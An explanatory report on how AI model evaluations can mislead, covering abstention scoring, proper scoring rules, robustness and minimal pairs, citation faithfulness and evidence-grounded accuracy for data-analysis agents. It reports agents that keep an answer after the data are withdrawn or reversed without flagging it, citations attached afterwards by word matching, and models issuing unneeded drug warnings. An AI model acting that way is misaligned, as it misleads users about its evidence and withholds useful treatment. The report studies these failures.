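A change in scoring affects rankings most when the models differ a lot in the behaviour that it rewards or penalises. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, hold back when they should not act. It normally counts holding back without telling the user as a failure. Giving half credit for holding back silently left the order of 17 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809, because some models hold back silently far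 more often than others.

Some leaderboards now give separate credit for avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index in which accuracy on the Omniscience questions counts for 10% and avoiding wrong answers on them counts for 5%. Most of the other tests in the index still give no credit for declining to answer.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

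A penalty for wrong answers can make declining the better choice, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it does not ensure that a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. The four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more often as the stated penalty rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score a program would get by always replying "I don't know".

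Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a weaker response in 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", which raised the rate to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to how much a mistake mattered.

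The models might have ignored the threshold because they could not estimate their own confidence. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, so poor confidence estimates were not the only problem. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading models' behaviour suggests that larger ones do better.

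A user can also apply the threshold outside the model, with a program that withholds any answer whose estimated confidence is too low. Moon's version worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon tuned and tested it on the same questions. When Moon tuned it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line. A clinic using such a filter would need to tune it on a good number of its own past questions with known answers.

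Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is a simplification. It sorts replies into correct, wrong and declined, so a slightly wrong dose and a fatal one lose the same number of points. It also has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably five days, but check the patient's kidneys". People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated thresholds well may still apply one that doesn't suit the stakes in ordinary use.

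### Scoring probabilities

If the model reports a probability, readers can apply their own thresholds, provided that the reported probability is close to the true one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an overconfident forecaster is as accurate as one who reports the true probability. An event has a true probability of 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. To calculate accuracy, we count both forecasts as predictions that the event will happen, so Alice and Bob are each right 60% of the time.

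The Brier score tells them apart. The expected scores, where lower is better, are:

Alice: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Bob: 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0)² = 0 + 0.4 = 0.40

More generally, for a true probability q and a forecast p,

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

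Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. If we used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, Alice's expected score would be 0.48 and Bob's 0.40. Bob would get the better score, because lower is better, even though he had no grounds for claiming certainty.

The Brier score is also connected to the losses from decisions. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores for single thresholds. If the losses from a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to 1, a reader who acts above threshold t loses t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss from a forecast of p is (1 − p)²/2 when the event happens and p²/2 when it does not, which is half the Brier score.

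The Brier score is therefore a good summary for a group of readers with widely different thresholds, but can mislead a reader with one particular threshold. For example, suppose some patients have a 6% true risk of serious illness, just above the clinic's threshold of 1/21. One model forecasts 4% for them and has an expected Brier score of about 0.057. Another forecasts 30% and has an expected score of 0.114, about twice as bad. But the clinic would flag these patients if it used the 30% forecast, at an expected cost of 0.94 each, and send them home if it used the 4% forecast, at an expected cost of 1.20 each. A clinic that knows its costs should compare models by those costs. Yang and colleagues also report calibration and market return, each of which can rank models differently from the Brier score.

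### Cut-off answers and wrong answers

A reply that stops before reaching an answer also counts as a mistake when accuracy is calculated. Developers usually limit the length of a model's output, and a model that works through a long calculation may reach the limit before it answers. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded how each reply ended before marking it. They collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

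With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of Qwen's 450 outputs on MATH (11%) were cut off without a final answer, as were 5 of DeepSeek's 300. This happened to none of the 750 outputs on ARC-Challenge. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five outputs finished, three with correct answers and two with wrong ones.

This difference matters to users because a longer output limit may fix a cut-off answer but won't fix a complete wrong one. In most uses, a cut-off answer also does less harm because the user can see that something has gone wrong. A clinic manager would notice that half a recommendation was missing, but would have no warning that a complete, confident recommendation was wrong.

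Yang and Hou also found that the marking method could reverse a comparison. A program that checked answers by fixed rules put DeepSeek 7.89 percentage points behind Qwen on MATH. Three language models then re-marked answers that the program might have rejected unfairly, such as correct answers in an unexpected format. After the changes that all three agreed on, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead. However, Yang and Hou had sent 70 of DeepSeek's answers for re-marking and only 24 of Qwen's, so DeepSeek had more chances to gain points. The reversal is good evidence that the program's marks were unreliable, but it does not show that DeepSeek was better.

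### Averages over uneven subtopics

A single accuracy figure can also hide poor performance on some subjects. Suppose a biology benchmark has 800 questions on microbiology, 100 on animals and 100 on plants. A model answers 95% of the microbiology questions correctly and 55% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%. A user who asks a fifth of their questions about microbiology and the rest about animals and plants should expect an accuracy of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%.

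Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of this problem, which they call HARMONY. They group a benchmark's questions into subtopics by how similarly a model responds to them. If subtopic i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the overall accuracy μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ.
2. Give each subtopic a weight pᵢ proportional to wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), where b sets how quickly the weight falls as a subtopic's accuracy moves away from the average. Scale the weights to add up to 1.
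3. Calculate H = −(1/log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where k is the number of subtopics.

H is 1 when the weight is spread evenly over the subtopics and 0 when one subtopic has all the weight. In the biology example, H is almost 0.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, taking more from the benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed significantly, in the statistical sense, on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research papers. A clinic should therefore be wary of a model's overall PubMedQA score, because a different mix of the same kinds of question could change it.

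HARMONY also has a weakness, because it falls even when subtopics differ only in size. If the model in the biology example had the same accuracy on all three subjects, the average would equal its accuracy on each one, but H would be only 0.58. The accuracy for each subtopic is more useful to a buyer, who can weight the figures by how often the clinic asks about each one.

### When accuracy is enough

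A defender of accuracy could reply that these complaints apply only to some tasks. If all errors cost the same and every case needs an answer, accuracy should be all that a user needs. This is correct, and it is easy to prove. With N cases and a cost of c for each error,

total cost = c × N × (1 − accuracy)

so the model with the highest accuracy also has the lowest cost. Model A and Model B would then be equally good, with 50 errors each. Guessing would be the right policy too, because a guess costs no more than a blank.

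Some office work comes close to this. Suppose a model sorts the clinic's post between two departments, and each misdirected letter causes the same short delay. The clinic could reasonably choose the most accurate model, as long as the test letters resembled its own post and the answer key was correct. To decide whether to use a model at all, the clinic would still have to compare the model's errors and cost with those of the receptionist who sorts the letters now.

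The antibiotic decision meets neither condition. A relapse is worse than a few unnecessary pills, and the model does not have to choose between five days and ten. It can reply that the trial and the guideline do not settle the question, and the manager can then call a pharmacist.

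## Robustness to changes in the question

Robustness, the first of the four properties that the clinic's manager needs, requires both stability and sensitivity. An answer is stable if it stays the same when only the wording, option order, spelling or tone of the question changes, and sensitive if it changes when a decisive fact does, such as whether the patients have weakened immune systems. Most benchmarks include each question once, in one form, so their accuracy scores do not directly measure either property.

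### Stable answers that ignore the facts

A program that answers "five days" to every question about the antibiotic is perfectly stable. Its answer stays the same when the question contains typing errors, but also when the state of a patient's immune system should change it.

Real models can come close to this. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Reordering the options changed only 0.3% of the answers from one model, Clef 27B. But it did badly on questions such as whether a product listing's price plus shipping was below 500.84 Swedish kronor. The correct answer was "yes" when a shipping fee of 24.03 brought the total to 500.83, and "no" when a fee of 24.05 brought it to 500.85. Clef 27B gave "yes" a probability of 0.09 both times, while GLM-5.3, a general model, gave it 1.00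 and then 0.00.

Developers who train a model to ignore irrelevant changes in a question also need to check that it still responds to relevant ones. A patient's age, for example, shouldn't affect an explanation of the clinic's opening hours, but it may affect a dose. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a method that reduces differences in the quality of replies when only a demographic detail changes. In a separate test on questions where the detail matters, the trained models still adapted to it.

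### Pair accuracy

To test sensitivity, researchers write minimal pairs. These are two versions of an item that differ in one decisive fact and have different correct answers. Pair accuracy gives credit only when the model answers both versions correctly:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs

A model that answers "yes" regardless of the shipping fee gets one version in each pair right, so its item accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is 0%.

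At higher accuracies, the result depends on how the errors are distributed across the pairs. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of items, and a model answers 160 of the 200 items correctly. Its item accuracy is 80%, and it makes 40 errors.

- If every error falls in a different pair, 40 pairs contain an error and pair accuracy is 60%.
- If the errors fall two to a pair, only 20 pairs contain an error and pair accuracy is 80%.
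- If the errors fall independently at random, we expect a pair accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

In general, for an item accuracy a of at least one half,

2a − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ a

If a model makes exactly one error in a pair of yes-or-no questions, it gave the same answer to both. The two models have the same item accuracy, but the one with a pair accuracy of 60% therefore gave the same answer twice in 40 pairs, even though the decisive fact had changed. The one with a pair accuracy of 80% changed its answer in every pair, but in the wrong direction in 20 of them.

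### Changing a decisive fact

*DecisionPivot* contains 7,800 questions of 13 kinds, such as whether two bookings clash or whether a user may open a folder. A program generates each question and computes its answer, which a second, independently written program checks. Zhuang and colleagues grouped related questions with different answers and gave credit only when a model got the whole group right. They call this score pair accuracy, although some groups have more than two questions. They also tested the models on 35 public test sets and combined the results into a score on which chance performance is 0.

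| Model | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Score on public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-27B AutoThink | 94.0% | 86.9% | 58.9 |
| Perplexity Decider | 83.4% | 70.1% | 57.0 |
| JEV-27B | 70.3% | 44.2% | 54.4 |
| Clef 27B | 60.0% | 24.9% | 52.4 |
| Random guessing | 39.6% | 16.1% | 0 |

Perplexity Decider and JEV-27B are less than three points apart on the public tests, but 26 points apart in pair accuracy. Part of this discrepancy may arise because the public tests cover different material. The public scores still predicted the order of the models fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across eight models. A buyer could have used these scores to choose the better model, but not to find out how often it would miss a decisive fact.

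StartLux built both the benchmark and the model at the top of the table. On a smaller set of 1,296 items, however, GLM-5.3 had a pair accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 85.9% for StartLux's model.

In many of the failures, the changed fact still affected the model's probabilities. In 78.6% of 2,400 yes-or-no pairs, Clef 27B gave "yes" a higher probability in the version where "yes" was correct, but it answered both versions correctly in only 25.0% of pairs. In the remaining 53.6 percentage points, the probability moved in the right direction but at least one answer was wrong. Users who set their own threshold, as the clinic did for hospital referrals, would gain little, because even the best single threshold, chosen using the correct answers, raised Clef 27B's pair accuracy only to 30.6%.

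Letting models reason before answering helped more. On pairs that depended on a total price, four models that answered in a single pass got at most 5% right, while AutoThink, which can reason before answering, got 57%. GLM-5.3's pair accuracy rose from 81.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 93.5% at a higher one, but the higher setting also had a larger output limit and different sampling.

On an easier test, nearly every model was sensitive. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, wrote 25 minimal pairs about the severity of computer failures and a short policy for grading them. For example, if a failure blocks essential work for everyone but no data is lost, the grade is 3 if there is no workaround and 1 if there is one. Each of the eleven model configurations they tested graded at least 48 of the 50 cases correctly. Clef 27B graded all 50 correctly, so its poor result on *DecisionPivot*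 does not mean that it ignores decisive facts in general. The policy has four short rules, whereas the product listing has 32 fields and requires addition. To test a model for its own use, a clinic would need pairs about as difficult as its own questions.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such pairs for prescribing. One rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml per minute. In one question the patient's value is 52, so the rule does not apply. The medical model Lingshu-32B correctly reasoned that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but then chose tramadol, citing a general concern about kidneys.

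Across 28 models, the average pair accuracy on 89 such pairs was 20.0%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 48.3%. A reply counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right set of options. The models were right 57.7% of the time when a patient's details triggered a warning, but only 37.1% when the details meant that a warning no longer applied. In the second case, 85.6% of the wrong answers mentioned the changed detail. A wrong answer could therefore reassure a doctor who checks only whether the model considered the patient's kidney function. Unnecessary warnings can deprive a patient of a useful drug, even though they may look like safe mistakes.

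### Changing only the wording

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested the stability of open models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. The tests used ten differently worded instructions, moved the correct option to different positions, and ran one fixed prompt with five random seeds, which vary the model's choice of words. For each test, the paper reported the range of accuracy and a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If seven of ten prompts produce answer A and three produce B, 24 of the 45 pairs agree (21 for A and 3 for B), so the consistency rate is 53%.

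On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 percentage points, depending on the model, even after the researchers left out one prompt that lowered every score. Depending on the order of the answer options, Llama-3.1 405B could score one point or twelve points higher than the smaller Llama-3.1 70B.

A model's accuracy can also stay nearly the same while its individual answers change. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy varied by only 2.3 points across the five random seeds, but the model gave the same answer all five times on just 37.9% of questions. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they reordered the options. This changed 4.9% of the answers of a model called Kev 27B but lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Stable accuracy is good enough for someone comparing averages, but not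 for the clinic's manager, who is relying on one answer.

Some of the reported instability comes from how answers are marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in twelve templates and marked the results in two ways. The older method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, instead of marking a written reply. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under this method, and 0.005 when a language model judged the written replies. This is strong evidence that earlier studies exaggerated the effect of wording on average scores. But the template still affected whether individual answers were right. When people marked a sample of the answers, all twelve templates led to the same mark on only 73% of questions, and on 52% for a set of graduate-level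 science questions.

### Patients' sex and style of writing

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) also changed details of how patients describe themselves, producing 800 versions in all from 200 descriptions. In some they swapped or removed references to the patient's sex, and in others they made the language more hesitant or more colourful. They left out conditions for which sex matters. Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home.

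Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that changes in sex and style affected the models more than the students, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. They used mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one, but is low when answers hardly vary. A model that orders tests for every patient is perfectly stable, yet its mutual information is zero. The models in this study recommended tests or other resources for nearly everyone, so their mutual information could be low even if they were stable. The students weren't always stable either, and recommended managing at home over 30% more often when they read summaries written by a language model instead of the original descriptions.

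Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, pointed out that the study also lacked a control for ordinary rewording. They repeated the sex and style tests on two Llama models and compared the effect of each change with that of a paraphrase that altered about the same share of the text. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. They used 100 patient descriptions, so they could have missed small effects. Their method can detect bias, however, since they used it to find that changing a biography's pronouns and other gendered words to female made two Qwen models slightly less likely to choose "professor" over "nurse".

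The same researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's sex changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%. Because these rates are so similar, there is little reason to suspect that the model is especially sensitive to sex. They are still a concern for clinical use, since each change altered about one answer in seven and neither should have mattered.

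### Where newer models have improved

Odd formatting affects newer models much less than older ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how far accuracy fell under the worst alteration of each type. Stray quotation marks, spaces and line breaks around the question lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, but by only 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5.

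The same three models still lost 9.4, 6.5 and 9.3 points when the questions contained typing errors or similar damage to words. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings, but reasoning made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test with damaged words, reasoning reduced that model's average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38.

A model's accuracy on clean text also poorly predicts how well it handles typing errors. *Brittlebench* found that a single type of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the model that sorted clean user requests most accurately lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as a newer model from the same family.

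More recent results are even better. Zhang and Qi paired 35 ordinary questions with altered versions, 15 with changed characters and 20 with an inserted instruction meant to mislead the model. Ten of the eleven model configurations answered all 35 ordinary questions correctly, so accuracy on those questions barely distinguished them. Scores on the altered versions ranged from 24 to 35. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol answered all 35 altered versions correctly, even with reasoning turned off.

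Agents have improved too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt robustness as an agent's success rate on paraphrased instructions divided by its rate on the originals, capped at 1. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*) and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 (Princeton University, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). A score of 1 means that the success rate didn't fall, but the agent may still have failed some tasks it had completed with the original instructions and completed others it had failed. Princeton University's *Key Findings* notes that agents still differ widely in how well they handle paraphrased instructions.

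Stability is harder to measure for open-ended answers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports highly consistent answers to 15 questions about bird flu, each asked 30 times in its original form and in five rephrased forms. The study compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, a method that, like BERTScore, can miss a negation.

### Whether the altered questions are fair

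An altered question may have a different correct answer from the one its author intended, which is a serious problem when language models write the alterations. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models produced 900 small changes to clinical questions, each meant to change the correct answer. Only 228 (25.3%) were valid. The most common fault was that the correct answer stayed the same, so a benchmark that used these items without checking them would penalise a model for rightly keeping its answer.

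The main studies took precautions against this. Zhuang and colleagues computed their answers, while Hou and colleagues had experts review every question and excluded any that failed. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of their alterations and experts check the riskiest types. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two language models to screen 285 rewritten questions and excluded any that either model rejected, which left 262 for comparison. Such screening makes the test fairer, but it may remove the more unusual wordings that real users would type.

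The altered questions may also be unnatural. Few shoppers have a budget so exact that a hundredth of a krona matters, so JEV-27B's pair accuracy of 44.2% does not estimate how often it would fail in a shop. But a model that gives the same answer on both sides of a price limit has not applied the limit correctly, however rare such prices are.

A clinic can meet both objections by using its own past questions. A pharmacist could take twenty of them, change one decisive fact in each and write down the new answer. Staff could then reword the original questions without correcting their typing errors.

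### Consistently wrong answers

A stable model can also be wrong every time. In *SCORE*, Qwen2-7B gave the most consistent answers across random seeds on two of the three test sets, though it was the smallest model and had low accuracy. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that if two models are equally accurate, the one that repeats its mistakes is arguably preferable. That makes sense for a developer, who can find and correct a repeatable mistake more easily.

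A model that always repeats its answer can be worse for a user than one whose errors vary. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If its errors are independent each time it is asked, and the user asks three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of being right rises to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If the model always repeats itself, the chance stays at 80%, even though three identical answers look like confirmation.

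Even so, the manager can detect some errors by rewording questions, without knowing the correct answers. If a question has only one correct answer and two equivalent wordings produce different answers, at least one of those answers is wrong. If this happens on a share d of questions, the model's average accuracy over the two wordings is at most 1 − d/2. For example, a model that changes its answer on 20 of 100 reworded questions has an average accuracy of at most 90% over both wordings. If it never changes its answer, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

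## Checking answers against evidence

The clinic's manager could catch a consistently wrong answer by checking it against its sources. Many systems now attach citations, but the cited document may not support the answer, and even if it does, the model may not have used it.

### True, cited, supported and grounded answers

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a model that is given a set of documents and asked "What is the capital of Germany?" The table extends their example, and its last column shows whether the answer depends on the documents.

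| Answer | True | Cited | Supported by its citation | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin", from memory, with no source | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Berlin", from memory, citing a page about the city's nightlife | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Berlin", from memory, citing an encyclopedia that agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Berlin", read in the encyclopedia, with no source | Yes | No | No | Yes |
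| "Munich", read in a mistaken web page and citing it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a model names Berlin as Germany's capital and links to an encyclopedia page, a reader cannot tell whether the answer came from that page or from the model's training data, with the page found afterwards to support it. Wallat and colleagues call finding a supporting source afterwards post-rationalisation. It does little harm with capital cities, but in a clinic it could make a recommendation drawn from training data look as if it came from the cited trial.

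Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a different Batman story, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

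The citation moved in this way for about one claim in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 10.7% of claims across all four sets. Three versions of the model trained further by rewarding correct answers did no better. The better source was still available, which suggests that the model chose its citations partly by matching words, although the added words do give the altered passage some connection to the claim.

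Khan and Bhuyan also show why such experiments need a control. In one variant, the researchers altered passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, so the citation rate before the alteration was 100%. After the alteration, the model cited them at least 79% of the time, which would look like a very high rate of post-rationalisation without that baseline.

### Intact, withdrawn and reversed data

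A more direct test of grounding is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with "AI scientists", agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Their main questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in single cells. For each question they prepared the data files in several versions:

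- **Intact:** the original files, plus a copy with the cells and genes in a different order and new identifiers. The evidence is the same in both.
- **Withdrawn:** files without the evidence for the correct option, for example because the researchers deleted a gene or a comparison group.
- **Reversed:** files that support a different option, for example because two genes have exchanged values.

The researchers chose a statistic for each question in advance and recomputed it on every file to confirm what the data supported. They also rewrote all the files with the same program, because during development one agent had noticed a swap by reading a file name left in the metadata.

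One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and PECAM1 is marked correct. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value in the original data. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 to withdraw the evidence. To reverse the evidence, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7.

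After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 observed that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left". The benchmark gave it full marks. The 16 runs on this question fell into three groups:

| Runs | Intact data | Withdrawn data | Reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a statement that the data do not support an answer | PAX7 |
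| 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| 11 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

To score such results, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let a(E), a(W) and a(R) be the agent's answers on the intact, withdrawn and reversed data, c\* the key, and c′ the option that the reversed data support. Flag(W) means that the agent says the withdrawn data do not support an answer. Then

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c\* and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′]

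EGA resembles pair accuracy but adds a version in which the decisive fact is missing. On the PECAM1 question, accuracy is 16/16 and EGA is 3/16. On the reversed data, the benchmark's own scoring rewards the wrong behaviour, giving full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the change and none to the 5 that followed it.

### Why one run cannot establish grounding

Zhang and Li prove that reading an agent's work as well as its answer, without editing the data, cannot establish grounding. For any run on the original data, there could be two agents that would both produce exactly that run, but only one would change its answer if someone reversed the data. The grader sees the same steps and answer from both, so it must give them the same score, although only one is grounded.

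Like the earlier argument about benchmark scores, this proof rules out a guarantee but still allows prediction. An agent that computes the right statistic and reports the result is probably more likely to be grounded than one that never opens the file.

The study's experiments with language-model judges suggest that records of an agent's work contain useful information, at least when the data have changed. The judges read records of runs on reversed data, along with the answer key for the original data. Under ordinary instructions, a Claude Opus 5.5 judge had only a 0.12 probability of scoring a run that followed the data above one that ignored it. When the researchers told the judge that matching the key was not enough, the probability rose to 0.83.

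### How often the agents followed the data

Zhang and Li ran each model three times on 18 questions.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit on withdrawn data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
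| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without any, but their EGA was 41%. They still earned 77% of the available credit after the researchers withdrew the evidence. Chance variation does not explain the changes in their answers, since reordering the intact data changed an answer no more often than rerunning the agent did.

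Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer when data was withdrawn but didn't state that anything was missing. If we require agents to explicitly state that data is missing, every agent's EGA falls to between 17% and 28%.

Much of the credit on withdrawn data comes from the multiple-choice format. The agents could report separately that the data did not support an answer, but they still had to pick an option, and a sensible test-taker would do that by elimination. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models' credit on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. The models never chose this option on intact data. Adding the option made less difference on reversed data, where credit for the old answer fell from 30% to 21%.

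To find out whether prior knowledge was competing with the data, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but their accuracy with data barely changed. They now followed reversed data in 93% of runs, compared with 58% before. The models were therefore able to analyse the data, and what they knew about the genes had often kept them from using the result. (The codes also removed other clues that names carry, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.)

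Eighteen questions are too few for precise estimates. For example, the 95% interval for how often Claude Sonnet 5 followed reversed data runs from 30% to 74%. The questions are also unusual in that a single statistic could settle each one, which was true of only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of those 22 because even the original data did not support the answer key. An agent that followed the original data on those four would have lost marks.

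Grounding an answer in the data does not guarantee that it is accurate. On a synthetic genetics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, its estimate became −1.87 and the true value −2.40. The estimate reversed exactly as the true value did, but both estimates were too far off to receive any credit.

### When it is rational to distrust the data

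A scientist who finds that a famous marker gene no longer seems to work will suspect an error in the data file before doubting the textbook. Keeping the answer PECAM1 may therefore be good judgment, and counting it as a failure seems unfair. The objection is stronger because the question is about which gene researchers used, and a model could correctly recall that from the published study.

A short calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the marker is PECAM1 rather than PAX7, and believes that one file in 100 has labels swapped in this way. If PAX7 really were the marker, the data would almost certainly show it. After seeing the reversed file, the odds in favour of PECAM1 are

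999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 to 1

so the agent should still be about 91% sure of PECAM1. Now suppose a model is 70% sure that five days of the antibiotic are enough, and then reads a trial that found the opposite. Even if one trial in ten is misleading in this way, the odds fall to (0.7 / 0.3) × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 to 1, and the model should be only about 19% sure. Holding on to the old answer is much harder to defend here, and the manager's question is of this kind.

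Zhang and Li reply that EGA does not penalise prior knowledge and measures only whether the answer still depends on the evidence supplied. They add that in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs. If the agents had been carefully sceptical, we would expect them to point out the contradiction and to accept unsurprising data more readily.

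This reply does not fully answer the objection, because an agent that gives good reasons for distrusting a reversed file still loses credit. EGA is a good measure of whether answers come from the supplied data, which is what a data-analysis benchmark is meant to test, but it is a poorer measure of how well an agent reasons about suspicious data. The most useful answer to the manager would report what the trial found and separately give any reasons to doubt it.

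### Claim-by-claim verification

Reversing the evidence takes work, and few users will do it for every answer. It is more common to check whether sources support what the answer says. Because a paragraph can be partly right, most methods check it one claim at a time:

1. **Split the text into claims.** "It worked as well as ten days and caused fewer side effects" becomes two claims, and the checker replaces "it" with "the five-day course" so that each makes sense alone.
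2. **Find sources.** To test a citation, the checker reads only the cited document. To test whether the claim is true, it can search more widely.
3. **Judge support.** The usual labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". If the trial report doesn't mention side effects, the second claim gets the last label, even if it happens to be true.

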